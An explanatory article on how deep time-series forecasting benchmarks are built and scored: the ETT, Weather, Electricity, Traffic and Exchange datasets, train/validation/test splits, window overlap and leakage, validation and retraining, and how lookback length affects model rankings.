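# Reproducibility in deep time-series forecasting benchmarks: random seeds, data splits, lookback windows and data limits

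## How a forecasting benchmark turns a series into a score

Time-series forecasting predicts future values of a measured quantity from its past values. Grid operators use it to forecast electricity demand, and road agencies use it to forecast traffic. Much of the deep-learning work on the subject concerns long-term forecasting, in which a neural network predicts up to several hundred future steps. Researchers rank these networks by their average error on a small set of public datasets. The best networks' errors often differ by less than 0.01, so details of the test procedure can decide which network ranks first.

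The basic procedure hardly varies. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026), a survey that also audits the code of published models, describes a single pipeline behind all the models it covers.

### From a table of measurements to an average error

A benchmark dataset is a table with C variables, also called channels, and T time steps. For example, it might contain seven readings from an electricity transformer, taken every hour for two years. The benchmark code cuts this table into windows. Each window contains L past steps (the lookback window), which the model receives as input, and the next H steps (the horizon), which the model has to predict. The code moves forward one step at a time (a stride of 1), so a stretch of n steps yields n − L − H + 1 windows. With L = H = 96, 1,000 hours yield 809 windows. Consecutive windows share 191 of their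 192 steps, so these 809 windows provide much less evidence than 809 non-overlapping windows would.

The series also has to be split in time. The earliest part serves for training, the next for validation and the last for testing, commonly in proportions such as 7:1:2. The code then standardises each channel c with the mean and standard deviation of its training part:

$$z_{c,t} = \frac{x_{c,t} - \mu_c^{\text{train}}}{\sigma_c^{\text{train}}}$$

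Standardising puts temperatures and electrical loads on one scale, so a benchmark can average errors across channels, but the result is no longer in degrees or kilowatts. A mean squared error of 0.37 means a root-mean-square error of about 0.61 training standard deviations. Always predicting the training mean would score about 1 if the test period had the same mean and spread as the training period.

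Many models normalise a second time, inside the network. They subtract each window's mean, and often divide by its standard deviation, before forecasting, then reverse the operation afterwards. This helps when a series drifts away from its training level.

Training minimises the squared error on the training windows. After each pass through them, the code measures the error on the validation period and stops training once that error has not improved for a few passes in a row (early stopping). It then evaluates the weights with the lowest validation error on the test period. Nearly all current models output the H future values in one step instead of feeding each prediction back in as input. The output layer therefore has a fixed length, so researchers usually train a separate network for each horizon.

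For N test windows, with forecast ŷ and true value y, the two standard scores are the mean squared error and the mean absolute error:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{NCH}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\hat{y}_{i,c,h}-y_{i,c,h}\right)^2 \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{NCH}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|\hat{y}_{i,c,h}-y_{i,c,h}\right|$$

Squaring makes the MSE sensitive to a few large misses, so the two scores can disagree about which model is better. Papers report both at H = 96, 192, 336 and 720, and often add the plain average of the four. *FARR* (2026), which presents a forecasting method, follows this pattern. It fits the scaler on the training split alone, measures errors in standardised units and gives the four horizons equal weight. Weighting the horizons equally gives early steps more weight than later ones. The first 96 steps count in all four scores and carry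 48% of the weight in the average, while steps 337 to 720 count only in the score at H = 720.

### The usual datasets

The same eight datasets appear in almost every paper. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) collected the ETT (electricity transformer temperature) data in two Chinese counties for *Informer*. Each ETT set contains a transformer's oil temperature and six measures of its load.

| Dataset | What it records | Channels | Time steps | Sampling | Main period, in steps |
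|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Transformer load and oil temperature | 7 | 17,420 | 1 hour | 24 (day) |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same, at a finer rate | 7 | 69,680 | 15 minutes | 96 (day) |
| Weather | Meteorological indicators, 2020 | 21 | 52,696 | 10 minutes | 144 (day) |
| Electricity | Consumption of individual customers | 321 | 26,304 | 1 hour | 24 (day), 168 (week) |
| Traffic | Road occupancy, San Francisco Bay Area | 862 | 17,544 | 1 hour | 24 (day), 168 (week) |
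| Exchange | Exchange rates of eight countries | 8 | 7,588 | 1 day | none |

Even these basic facts need checking. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists the ETTm sets as 5-minute data, but the correct interval is 15 minutes. The lengths confirm this, since the ETTm sets have 69,680 time steps, four times the 17,420 in the hourly ETTh sets.

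The same H covers different spans of real time depending on the sampling rate. A horizon of 96 is four days on the hourly sets, one day on ETTm1 and ETTm2, and 16 hours on Weather. ETTm1 and ETTh1 come from one transformer at two sampling rates, and ETTm2 and ETTh2 come from another, so a model that wins on all four ETT sets has passed fewer than four independent tests.

### The models, and a forecast with no parameters

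The simplest of the recurring models is DLinear, which Zeng and colleagues introduced as a challenge to more elaborate designs. It separates the input x into a smooth trend, by a moving average M, and a remainder, then maps each to the horizon with one matrix of weights:

$$\hat{y} = W_t M x + W_s (I - M)x$$

The two terms add up to a single matrix applied to x, as Ait Yahia and colleagues point out, so the decomposition changes how the model trains but doesn't let it express any new forecasts. Zeng and colleagues found that such linear models had 20 to 50% lower error than the best transformer of the time on most of their benchmarks. They suspected that much of the transformers' earlier advantage came from predicting all steps at once, because the older methods they had been compared with predicted one step at a time and accumulated errors.

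Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, use attention layers to compute how strongly each piece of the input should influence every other piece. PatchTST cuts the history of each variable into short segments, called patches, and applies attention across the patches. iTransformer treats the whole history of one variable as a single piece and applies attention across variables. TimeMixer is a mixer, a type of model that uses small fully connected networks in place of attention. It combines trend and seasonal components from several coarser copies of the series.

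Pretrained forecasting models, also called time-series foundation models, learn once from a large collection of series. A user can then apply them zero-shot, meaning to a dataset they weren't trained on. Amazon's Chronos converts values into discrete tokens and processes them with a language-model architecture. Its first release included models with 20 million to 710 million parameters. The first version of Google's TimesFM had about 200 million parameters, and the first versions of Salesforce's Moirai had 14 million to 311 million. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, built Toto for monitoring data. For comparison, DLinear has 18,624 parameters at L = H = 96.

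These models also differ in how they treat multiple variables. A channel-independent model, such as DLinear or PatchTST, forecasts each variable from its own past only, using the same weights for all of them. One window of the Traffic dataset therefore provides 862 training examples, one per sensor, and the size of the model does not depend on the number of sensors. iTransformer is channel-dependent, so its forecast for one sensor can also use the past of all the others. This gives it more information but makes it less robust when the relations between variables change.

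Any of these models should at least beat the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last observed cycle and has nothing to train. For a period of w steps, the forecast h steps ahead is

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = x_{t+h-w\lceil h/w\rceil}$$

so that with hourly data and w = 24, the forecast for 3 p.m. on any future day is the last observed 3 p.m. value. On Electricity at H = 96, Zeng and colleagues obtained an MSE of 1.588 by repeating the very last value. Ait Yahia and colleagues obtained 0.321 by repeating the last day, and 0.133 with a linear map fitted by least squares. Much of the distance from a poor forecast to a good one on this dataset is therefore a matter of knowing that days resemble each other. On Exchange, which has no cycle, they used the last value as the naive forecast, and it did better than the linear map: 0.081 against 0.084 at H = 96, and 0.810 against 0.916 at H = 720. Papers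 almost never report a seasonal naive score on these datasets, and the survey recommends adding one to every results table.

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) builds the comparison into the metric. It divides a forecast's absolute error by the average error that the seasonal naive rule makes over the n steps of known history:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|\hat{y}_{t+h}-y_{t+h}\right|}{\frac{1}{n-w}\sum_{j=w+1}^{n}\left|y_j-y_{j-w}\right|}$$

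A MASE below 1 means the forecast's error is smaller than the naive rule's average error on the past of the same series. The units cancel, so MASE is easier to compare across datasets than a standardised MSE. It is common in evaluations of pretrained models but rare in the tables for models trained on the benchmark.

### Where the protocol came from

Much of this procedure goes back to *Informer* and its public code. Zhou and colleagues released the ETT data, normalised the inputs, trained with early stopping, and computed MSE and MAE over windows taken at stride 1. However, they used different horizons, from 24 to 960 steps on the hourly sets, and a different Weather dataset, with hourly records from nearly 1,600 places in the United States. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, credit *Informer* with the horizons 96, 192, 336 and 720, but *Informer*'s experiments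 do not use those four together.

*Autoformer* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) fixed the input at 96 steps for every dataset except a small one on influenza, used the four horizons that are now standard, and introduced the present Weather, Electricity, Traffic and Exchange sets. Its code page credits the *Informer* repository as one source of its code and data. Later authors reused the code along with the datasets, and so inherited choices that nobody had argued for. The README in a copy of the *Informer* GitHub repository lists the defaults: an input of 96 steps, early stopping after three passes without improvement, two repeats of each experiment, and outputs left in standardised units. It also records that the developers had to update the results of every method after a user questioned how the code scaled the data, which changed all the published scores even though the models were the same.

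### How close the leading models are

*Most-Recent Anchoring with Recurrent Ordering for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) proposes a model named MARO and compares it with other recent ones. These are some of its test MSEs at H = 96, with the spread reported for MARO alone:

| Dataset | MARO | SRSNet | TimeKAN | Amplifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.354 ± 0.0005 | 0.366 | 0.370 | 0.373 |
| ETTm1 | 0.287 ± 0.0033 | 0.288 | 0.290 | 0.292 |
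| Weather | 0.145 ± 0.0008 | 0.147 | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Electricity | 0.126 ± 0.0004 | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.132 |
| Traffic | 0.340 ± 0.0031 | 0.361 | 0.388 | 0.391 |

MARO's lead on Traffic is 0.021, about seven times its spread, and is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead on ETTm1 is 0.001, less than a third of the spread, and SRSNet has the lower MAE there (0.341 against 0.346). On ETTh1, MARO has the better average over four horizons (0.396 against 0.404), but SRSNet is ahead at H = 720 (0.426 against 0.440). Other papers report gaps as narrow as the one on ETTm1. *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* (2026) reports a spread over random seeds for every model it compares, and the best two on ETTm2 score 0.255 ± 0.003 and 0.256 ± 0.003. In *SETTer* (2026), the three best models on Electricity at H = 192 score 0.144, 0.145 and 0.146.

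A single model's score can vary by more than that from one paper to the next. For TQNet, a small attention-based network, *FARR* reports an MSE of 0.371 on ETTh1 at H = 96, while *Compose the Horizon* (2026) reports 0.383. This difference of 0.012 is as large as MARO's lead over SRSNet on the same dataset and horizon.

### Settings that move the score, and two senses of "reproducible"

Four settings can change a score while the model's design stays the same: where the series is split, how long the lookback window is, how much of the data the code uses for training or scoring, and how many random seeds the researchers run. The data-loader option drop-last, for example, discards the final incomplete batch, so some test windows are not scored. Papers also make different but defensible choices of lookback length. Among papers from the autumn of 2026, the main comparison uses 96 steps in *Compose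 the Horizon*, 512 in *SETTer* and 672 in *FARR*, while *Dual-Context Analog Retrieval for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) selects 96, 336 or 512 separately for each setting.

"Reproducible" therefore needs two meanings here. In the narrow sense, someone reruns the published code on the same data with the same settings and gets the same numbers, apart from small differences due to hardware. In the wider sense, someone sets up the comparison in a different but equally reasonable way and reaches the same conclusion, for instance that one model forecasts better than another. A result can be reproducible in the narrow sense but not in the wider one. A faithful rerun of *Informer*'s early code would have reproduced its early scores even though the scaling behind them was questionable.

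The choice of forecast horizons can change which model ranks first. In *Position*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) tuned five leading models with the same search procedure and trained more than 3,500 networks in all. For four of the models (DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer, a transformer that attends to both patches and variables), they averaged the MSE over six datasets and three of the four horizons, leaving out a different horizon each time. TimeXer came first when they left out H = 96 or H = 192, DLinear when they left out H = 336, and iTransformer when they left out H = 720. Most of the margins were tiny. Without H = 96, for example, TimeXer scored 0.435, iTransformer 0.437 and PatchTST 0.438.

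## Splitting the series into training, validation and test periods

Researchers divide each benchmark series by date into a training period, a validation period for tuning the model and a test period for scoring it. They mostly follow two conventions. They split the four ETT datasets into 12 months for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing. For Weather, Electricity, Traffic and Exchange, they use the first 70% of the time steps for training, the next 10% for validation and the final 20% for testing. The data files do not specify a split, so readers cannot tell from a dataset's name which period a score covers.

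### One dataset name, several test periods

The ETT convention counts a month as 30 days. On ETTh1, 12/4/4 months therefore means 8,640, 2,880 and 2,880 hours, which add up to 14,400 of the 17,420 hours in the file. The last 3,020 hours, 17% of the record, play no part. Papers often shorten this split to 6:2:2. Ait Yahia and colleagues do so in their list of datasets, and explain in the text that the percentages apply to the first 20 months only. Someone who overlooks this, or who runs ETTh1 through a loader written for the other datasets, gets a different test:

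| Split of ETTh1 | Training hours | Validation hours | Test hours | Position of the test period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12/4/4 months (the convention) | 8,640 | 2,880 | 2,880 | hours 11,521 to 14,400 |
| 60/20/20% of the whole file | 10,452 | 3,484 | 3,484 | hours 13,937 to 17,420 |
| 70/10/20% of the whole file | 12,194 | 1,742 | 3,484 | hours 13,937 to 17,420 |

Splitting the whole file moves the start of the test period about 100 days later. The conventional test period and the later one share only 464 hours, or 19 days. The model also gets 21% or 41% more training data. The unit of measurement changes too, because the scaling depends on the training period. If the longer training period has a 10% higher standard deviation, the same forecasts have a 17% lower MSE.

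Published experiments also differ in how they split the data. The original Informer experiments used the 12/4/4-month split on ETT, but divided Electricity into 15, 3 and 4 months and their own Weather data into 28, 10 and 10 months. Their Electricity series covered two years, whereas the current file covers three (26,304 hours). Their four-month test period is about 2,900 hours long, compared with about 5,260 hours when the 70/10/20 rule is applied to the current file. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque, 2026) averaged Electricity, Traffic and Weather to daily values and tested on the last 28 days, whereas the usual test period on Electricity is about 219 days. These choices suited the researchers' questions, but the resulting scores are not comparable with those in a standard table.

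### Whether a window may cross a boundary

With L = H = 720, one window of hourly data spans 60 days, so many windows straddle the line between two periods. The benchmark code needs a rule for them. One rule lets the inputs of a test window reach back into the validation period and requires only the H targets to lie inside the test period. A test period of n steps then yields n − H + 1 windows. A stricter rule keeps inputs and targets inside the test period, which leaves n − L − H + 1. For the 2,880 test hours of ETTh1, the numbers are:

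| Test windows on ETTh1 | L = 96 | L = 336 | L = 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 96, inputs may reach back | 2,785 | 2,785 | 2,785 |
| H = 96, inputs may not | 2,689 | 2,449 | 2,065 |
| H = 720, inputs may reach back | 2,161 | 2,161 | 2,161 |
| H = 720, inputs may not | 2,065 | 1,825 | 1,441 |

The strict rule shrinks the test and also makes its targets depend on L, because the first L hours of the test period serve only as input. At L = 720 the model is not scored on the first 30 of the 120 test days, while at L = 96 only the first four are excluded. If the longer window gives a lower error, a researcher cannot tell whether the extra history helped or the first month was hard to forecast. Letting inputs start before the test period avoids this, because the targets are then the same for every L. It also causes no leakage, because a real forecaster would already have those past values.

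If a training window's targets ran into the validation period, the model would train on values that are later used to decide when to stop training. *Calibration Bets on the Past* (Ye and Wanjiku, 2026), a study of stock-market volatility, assigns each example to the period that contains the last day of its five-day target, and allows its 64 days of input to extend back across the boundary.

In the data loader of the Informer repository, which many later projects adapted, the validation and test slices start L steps before their periods, so inputs can include steps from the preceding period. Some settings require this. Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted linear maps to Exchange at L = H = 720 and tuned them on the validation period, which has about 759 days, too few for a complete window of 1,440. Researchers who write their own loader should still state their rule, because readers cannot infer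 it from the score.

### What the validation period decides

The validation period influences the final model even though the optimiser never fits weights to it. Researchers use it for early stopping and to choose the learning rate, the network size and, if they tune it, the lookback window. They assume that the weights and settings that do best in the validation period will also do well in the test period.

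Cerqueira and colleagues tested how reliably validation error identifies the best model. On 11 collections of series, they tuned ten neural architectures with 20 random settings each, estimated each architecture's MASE on validation data, and compared the estimate with the error on later data. They repeated this with three seeds, giving 33 comparisons of ten models. When every series appeared in training, as in the usual benchmarks, choosing the model with the lowest estimated error on an ordinary split by time found the best model in a third of the comparisons. The estimates differed from the true MASE by 0.092 on average, but the chosen model was only 0.012 worse than the best one, against a typical MASE of about 0.85. Validation therefore found a good model fairly reliably, but papers that rank models by the third decimal depend on it finding the best one, which it often failed to do.

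On Exchange, tuning on the validation period can make test error worse. Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted their linear maps by ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights, and used the validation period to choose the strength of the penalty. With six candidate strengths, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹, the full linear map had a test MSE of 0.916 at H = 720. When they widened the range to 10⁻⁸ to 10², a stronger penalty performed best on the validation data, but the test MSE rose to 1.10, which is 20% worse and even further behind the last-value forecast. They see this as a sign that the series behaves differently in the two periods.

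Such a failure is unsurprising given how short the validation period is. At H = 720, its 759 days yield about 40 windows, and any two of them share at least 681 of their 720 target days. The validation period therefore covers little more than one long episode in the history of eight exchange rates. Because the map works on windows with their mean removed, a very strong penalty pushes the forecast towards the average of the last 720 days. That forecast would work well if the rates returned to their old level, but would fail if they kept drifting. Early stopping for a neural network would depend on the same 40 windows.

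The validation period is also the most recent data before the test period, but the usual procedure never trains on it. On ETTh1, the last training target is therefore four months older than the first test target. To use the newer data, some researchers retrain on the training and validation periods together after choosing settings. N-BEATS, a well-known neural forecaster, was trained this way, but NLinear and DLinear, the linear models from Zeng and colleagues, were not.

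Madhusudhanan, Jawed and Schmidt-Thieme (2024), in *Hyperparameter Tuning MLP's for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, compared the two practices on 20 datasets from the Monash repository, a public collection of forecasting data. They used NLinear and deeper variants of it. For each dataset they ran 4,860 combinations of lookback length, architecture, output layer, learning rate, weight penalty, seed and validation strategy, 97,200 evaluations in all. In their table of best results, retraining gave the lower MASE on ten datasets and the higher on nine, with one tie. Most differences were small:

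| Dataset | MASE without retraining | MASE after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| M4 Hourly | 1.421 ± 0.192 | 1.188 ± 0.114 |
| Tourism Quarterly | 1.731 ± 0.018 | 1.631 ± 0.038 |
| Traffic Hourly | 0.802 ± 0.002 | 0.801 ± 0.013 |
| NN5 Weekly | 0.875 ± 0.063 | 1.143 ± 0.050 |
| M3 Yearly | 4.168 ± 0.063 | 35.640 ± 33.024 |

On M3 Yearly, retraining made the forecasts much worse, and the retrained runs also differed widely from each other, with a spread of 33. Madhusudhanan and colleagues suspect that settings chosen on the shorter training period no longer fit once the validation data are added. Retraining also leaves no validation data for detecting a failed run. They recommend tuning the validation strategy like any other setting. That would need another held-out period, because a model trained on the validation data cannot be scored on it. In a comparison on the standard benchmarks, every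 model should follow the same practice, and the paper should state which one it used.

### Testing on more than one period

A single split measures performance in one stretch of the calendar. On ETTh1 that is 120 days, from which no one can learn how a model copes with a whole year. Several procedures widen the test, and they differ in cost and in what they measure:

| Procedure | What the researcher does | Trainings per model and seed | What it measures |
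|---|---|---|---|
| Single split | Trains once and averages over one test period | 1 | Error in that period |
| Rolling origin, no retraining | Trains once and moves the starting point of the forecast through the test period | 1 | How the error of one fixed model changes over time |
| Walk-forward | Moves all three periods forward and retrains each time | K, for K test periods | How the whole procedure performs under different conditions |
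| Split across series | Trains on some series and validates on the later part of others | 1 to K | How well a model transfers to new series |

The standard benchmarks already use a rolling origin, since they score a window at every step of the test period, but they average all the errors into one number. Reporting the error for each month would require no extra training and would show whether a model's lead comes from a few unusual weeks.

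Walk-forward evaluation requires more training runs than a single split. Ye and Wanjiku used daily data on 501 companies in the S&P 500 share index to forecast which shares would be most volatile over the next five days. For each test year from 2018 to 2025, they trained the models on seven years of data, validated them on the following year and tested them on the year after that. The training period always had the same length, so a later fold could not look better because it had more data. With seven architectures and ten seeds, the eight test years required 560 training runs, against 70 for a single test year. To limit the computation, Ye and Wanjiku chose the network settings once, on data up to 2016, and used them for all eight years. Choosing them afresh each year would have been closer to practice but would have required eight searches.

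Ye and Wanjiku studied how to store a trained network's internal values in 4 bits, which requires choosing the range that those bits cover. They used a sample from the validation year to set the range for the following test year. Narrow ranges did better under typical market conditions, but lost part of their advantage when share movements in the test year were more dispersed than in the earlier data. If they had tested on one calm year instead of several years, they would have recommended the narrow range without discovering this weakness.

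The usual datasets leave limited room for additional folds. On ETTh1, the 3,020 unused hours are just enough for one more fold of the conventional lengths, moved forward by four months. That second fold would double the amount of training and use data that most papers leave out. Longer series allow more folds, but a dataset that covers only one year, such as Weather, cannot be used to test a model on a second winter.

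Splitting across series measures how well a model forecasts series it was not trained on. In their main experiment, Cerqueira and colleagues kept 30% of the series out of training entirely, so they first appeared in the test. Models selected by validating on unseen series then had a lower average MASE, between 0.857 and 0.877 depending on the variant, against 0.883 with the ordinary split by time. When all series were present from the start, the split by time did better, with 0.849 against 0.859 to 0.871 for the others. The usual benchmarks test on the same sensors and customers they train on, so the split by time suits them. A company that keeps adding new customers has more reason to validate on unseen ones. Variants with K folds take roughly K times as much training, but a single split across series did as well as most of them.

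### Reading the spread across periods

Once a study has several test periods, it is tempting to report the mean error with its standard deviation and to call two models equal if their ranges overlap. That usually overstates the uncertainty about which is better. Some periods are harder than others for every model, so the scores rise and fall together. For models A and B,

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

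and a large covariance makes the difference far steadier than either score. Suppose A has errors of 0.30, 0.42, 0.38 and 0.50 in four periods, and B has 0.31, 0.44, 0.39 and 0.52. Their means are 0.400 and 0.415, with standard deviations of 0.083 and 0.088, and the ranges overlap almost completely. Yet A wins every time, by 0.015 on average with a standard deviation of only 0.006.

In *Gaussian Mixture Copula Processes for Irregular Multivariate Time Series*, Klötergens, Hanika and colleagues (2026) tested every model on the same five random partitions of weather stations or hospital patients. On the weather data, three of their models had mean scores of −3.969, −4.078 and −4.135 (lower is better), with standard deviations of 0.305, 0.308 and 0.304. They attribute this spread to differences in difficulty between partitions, and the near-identical standard deviations fit that explanation.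 As a rule of thumb, they treat a lead of about one reported standard deviation as consistent across partitions and statistically meaningful. Publishing the difference between models on each partition would be better, since readers could then check the consistency.

*Hopformer* (2026), which presents a transformer for forecasting, applies the same reasoning to successive starting points. It reports the spread over starting points separately from the spread over seeds, as a measure of changing difficulty and not as a standard error. To compare two models, it averages over seeds, takes the difference in loss at each starting point, and resamples whole blocks of neighbouring starting points, because errors a few steps apart are strongly related.

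Paired differences can also make a result look too certain. Folds share training data: in Ye and Wanjiku's design, consecutive folds have six of their seven training years in common. An ordinary t-test treats the R differences as independent. The Nadeau–Bengio correction enlarges the standard error according to the sizes of the test and training sets:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}}$$

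A worked example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) uses 50 differences from ten-fold cross-validation, with a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The ordinary test gives t = 4.42 and a p-value of 0.000055. The correction for reused data depends on the ratio of test set size to training set size, which is one ninth in ten-fold cross-validation. It lowers t to 1.73, below the 2.01 needed for significance at the 5% level. The correction assumes random resampling, so it is only a rough guide for successive years, but the example shows how much reusing data can exaggerate the significance of a result.

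### Why windows cannot be split at random

Drawing the test set at random, as researchers do in much of machine learning, puts test targets into the training set when windows overlap. Suppose someone assigns each window to training with a probability of 70%, with L = H = 96. The windows on both sides of a test window are also left out of training in only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases. In the other 91%, at least one training window contains 95 of the 96 target values, again as targets. A network that memorises its training windows can then reproduce most of the forecast from memory. If the validation windows are also random, their error keeps falling as the network memorises, so early stopping may come far too late.

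Each test window can share steps with up to 382 training windows, 191 on each side. If test windows were scattered at random, removing every overlapping training window would leave almost no training data. Splitting the series at a few points in time only requires discarding windows near those points. Madhusudhanan and colleagues list random validation, used in earlier work on the forecasting model DeepAR, as a third strategy, but they did not run it because their software expected continuous periods.

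*Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (Asif, Asif and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. Its table had 414 rows but only 46 independent observations, because merging two files had made each crop's yearly record appear nine times. With a random split, a tree-based model reached an R² of 0.994, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the mean. Holding out whole years lowered the same model's R² to −0.20 on the same rows. Randomly splitting the overlapping windows in standard forecasting benchmarks also puts shared data in both the training and test sets, but neighbouring windows are shifted copies rather than exact ones, so the size of this drop does not carry over.

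Random assignment is much safer when the units do not overlap. Klötergens and colleagues assign whole patients, so no patient's record appears on both sides of the split. Splitting strictly by time does not prevent every leak. Ye and Wanjiku's panel follows current S&P 500 companies back to 2008. Companies that went bankrupt or left the index earlier are missing from the older test years, so the choice of companies leaks future information into the data before it is split.

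## Choosing the lookback window

After splitting the data, researchers choose the length L of the lookback window. The benchmark files contain months or years of history, so the data don't determine L. A longer window contains more information but is harder to learn from. This tradeoff differs between models, so changing L can change which model ranks first.

### What a longer window adds

A lookback window must be at least as long as a cycle to reveal it. The weekly cycle in Traffic lasts 168 hours, but L = 96 covers only four days. A window from Monday to Thursday looks much like one from Tuesday to Friday, but a working day follows the first and a Saturday follows the second. A model that receives only the measured values can barely distinguish these cases, so training on squared error pushes its forecast towards a value between the two outcomes. With L = 168, the window contains the same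 hour of the same weekday for every hour of the coming week. On Weather, 96 steps cover less than one day.

Sun, Wu and Boning (2025), in *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need*, use a sine wave that repeats every 100 steps to illustrate how the lookback window L can affect model comparisons. With L = 100, a linear model can forecast the wave without error by copying the value from 100 steps earlier. With L = 3, they argue, a non-linear model might do better than a linear one. A benchmark that fixed L at 3 would then favour the non-linear model, even though the linear model could forecast without error given a longer window.

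The example needs a correction, because a linear model can forecast a noise-free sine wave from just two past values. Every sine wave with angular frequency ω satisfies

$$x_{t+1} = 2\cos(\omega)\,x_t - x_{t-1}$$

The argument does hold for a repeating pattern of arbitrary shape, such as a daily load curve with a sharp morning peak. Such a pattern is a sum of many sine waves, and a linear rule may need all 100 values to reproduce it. The argument also holds for a sine wave with measurement noise. To forecast 25 steps ahead from two neighbouring values, the linear rule multiplies them by about 15.9 and −15.9, so independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 produce a forecast error of about 0.23. Copying the value from one period earlier gives an error of 0.01.

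A longer window gives the model more parameters to learn. A linear map from L inputs to H outputs has LH + H parameters. With a horizon of H = 96, that is 9,312 parameters at L = 96 and 69,216 at L = 720. In the code audit by Ait Yahia and colleagues, TQNet grows from 0.66 million to 3.02 million parameters over the same range of L, because the width of its attention layer equals L.

A longer lookback window adds inputs but no training data. At H = 96, the 8,640 training hours of ETTh1 yield 8,449 windows with L = 96 and 7,825 with L = 720, but the number of non-overlapping windows falls from 45 to 10. If the extra steps contain nothing useful, the model still fits accidental correlations between them and the training targets, which distort its forecasts on new data. In ordinary least squares with n independent examples, each useless input raises the expected squared error by about 1/n of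 the noise variance.

### How the best length depends on the amount of data

*Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) divides the expected error into two parts. The first is the error that even a perfect model would make because its input is only L steps long, and it falls as L grows. The second comes from learning with limited data and a model of limited size, and it eventually rises with L. The paper derives the best window length from the trade-off between them.

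They describe the information in a window by its intrinsic dimension d, roughly the number of independent features needed to reconstruct it. This number grows with L, approximately in proportion for long windows. They also assume that the features differ in importance, with the variance of the i-th feature proportional to i^(−α) for some α above 1. If data are plentiful and the model is large enough for noise to be the main obstacle, the error is, apart from a constant,

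$$E(d) \approx \frac{A}{(\alpha-1)\,d^{\,\alpha-1}} + \frac{B N d}{D}$$

Here D is the number of training examples and N is the size of the model, which they picture as the number of regions in which it fits a separate linear rule. A and B depend on the dataset and the horizon. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best dimension:

$$d^{*} = \left(\frac{A D}{B N}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The best window therefore gets longer with more training data and shorter with a larger model. With α = 1.5, ten times as much data makes d* 4.6 times as large. If data are so scarce that the model in effect memorises single examples, d* grows much more slowly, in proportion to ln D / ln ln D, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 examples raises it by only 14%. If the model is too small to exploit its data, the amount of data hardly affects d*.

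To test the theory, Shi and colleagues held the model and the amount of training data fixed and varied L. They found a best L for each amount of data, and it increased with more data. It also varied widely between datasets. For a linear model, the best L was below 30 steps on the full training period of Exchange, but above 300 on ETTh1 with only 11% of its training data. They attribute this to a larger α on Exchange, where a few features carry most of the information and older values add little. The linear maps that did worse than a last-value forecast on Exchange had 720 inputs, so an overlong window may partly explain their poor result.

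Under the theory, channel-independent and channel-dependent models should also do best with different windows, because channel-independent models have a smaller d and more training examples. Shi and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare each model at its own best L. They add that a model is not better merely because its error keeps falling as the window grows, although papers often present this as an advantage.

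Their formulas rely on idealised assumptions, such as a model that divides the input space evenly, and contain constants that are unknown for a new dataset. The formulas explain why a best L exists and which way it moves, but researchers still have to find its value by experiment.

### Recognising which series a window comes from

A long window can help even when the distant past has no direct influence on the future. Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, studied models that share one set of weights across many series, as a channel-independent model does for the 862 sensors in Traffic. Such a model has to infer from the window what kind of series it is dealing with, and then forecast that series. If φ stands for the process that generated the series, the forecast with the lowest squared error is an average over all plausible processes:

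$$\mathbb{E}[x_t \mid \text{window}] = \int \mathbb{E}[x_t \mid \text{window}, \phi]\; p(\phi \mid \text{window})\, d\phi$$

Suppose half of the series follow the rule x_t = 0.9 x_{t−1} + ε and the other half follow x_t = −0.9 x_{t−1} + ε, where ε is noise with variance 1. Under both rules, each value depends only on the previous value and noise. But a model given only the last value has no information about which rule applies, so its best forecast is always zero, with a mean squared error of 5.26. If the rule were known, the error would be 1. Over a longer window, values tend to keep their sign under the first rule and alternate under the second, so the model can infer the rule and bring its error down towards 1.

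Butera and colleagues proved a more general result. If each process depends on its last P values, and those values are not enough to identify the process, then a shared model needs a window longer than P to reach the lowest possible error. In a simulation, they generated 1,000 series from different non-linear processes, all with P = 2. A small recurrent network trained on a single series came close to the lowest possible error with two past values, but one trained on all the series needed a far longer window. They then gave a shared network two recent values plus 46 older ones from a stretch that ended 50 steps earlier, and it also came close. Because of the gap, the older values could not have influenced the target directly, so they must have helped the network identify the process.

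Butera and colleagues gave two pretrained models the latest 24 hours of data and an additional stretch from more than two weeks earlier. On most of the four real datasets, lengthening the older stretch lowered the error much as lengthening an ordinary window did. The pretrained models also needed longer windows than a PatchTST trained on the target dataset to reach the same error.

Better accuracy with a longer window is therefore weak evidence that a model has captured long-range dependence. Models that can recognise a series in another way may also need less history. For instance, CycleNet learns a separate repeating cycle for each variable, subtracts it, and forecasts the remainder with a small network or a single linear layer.

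### Tuning the window for ten model variants

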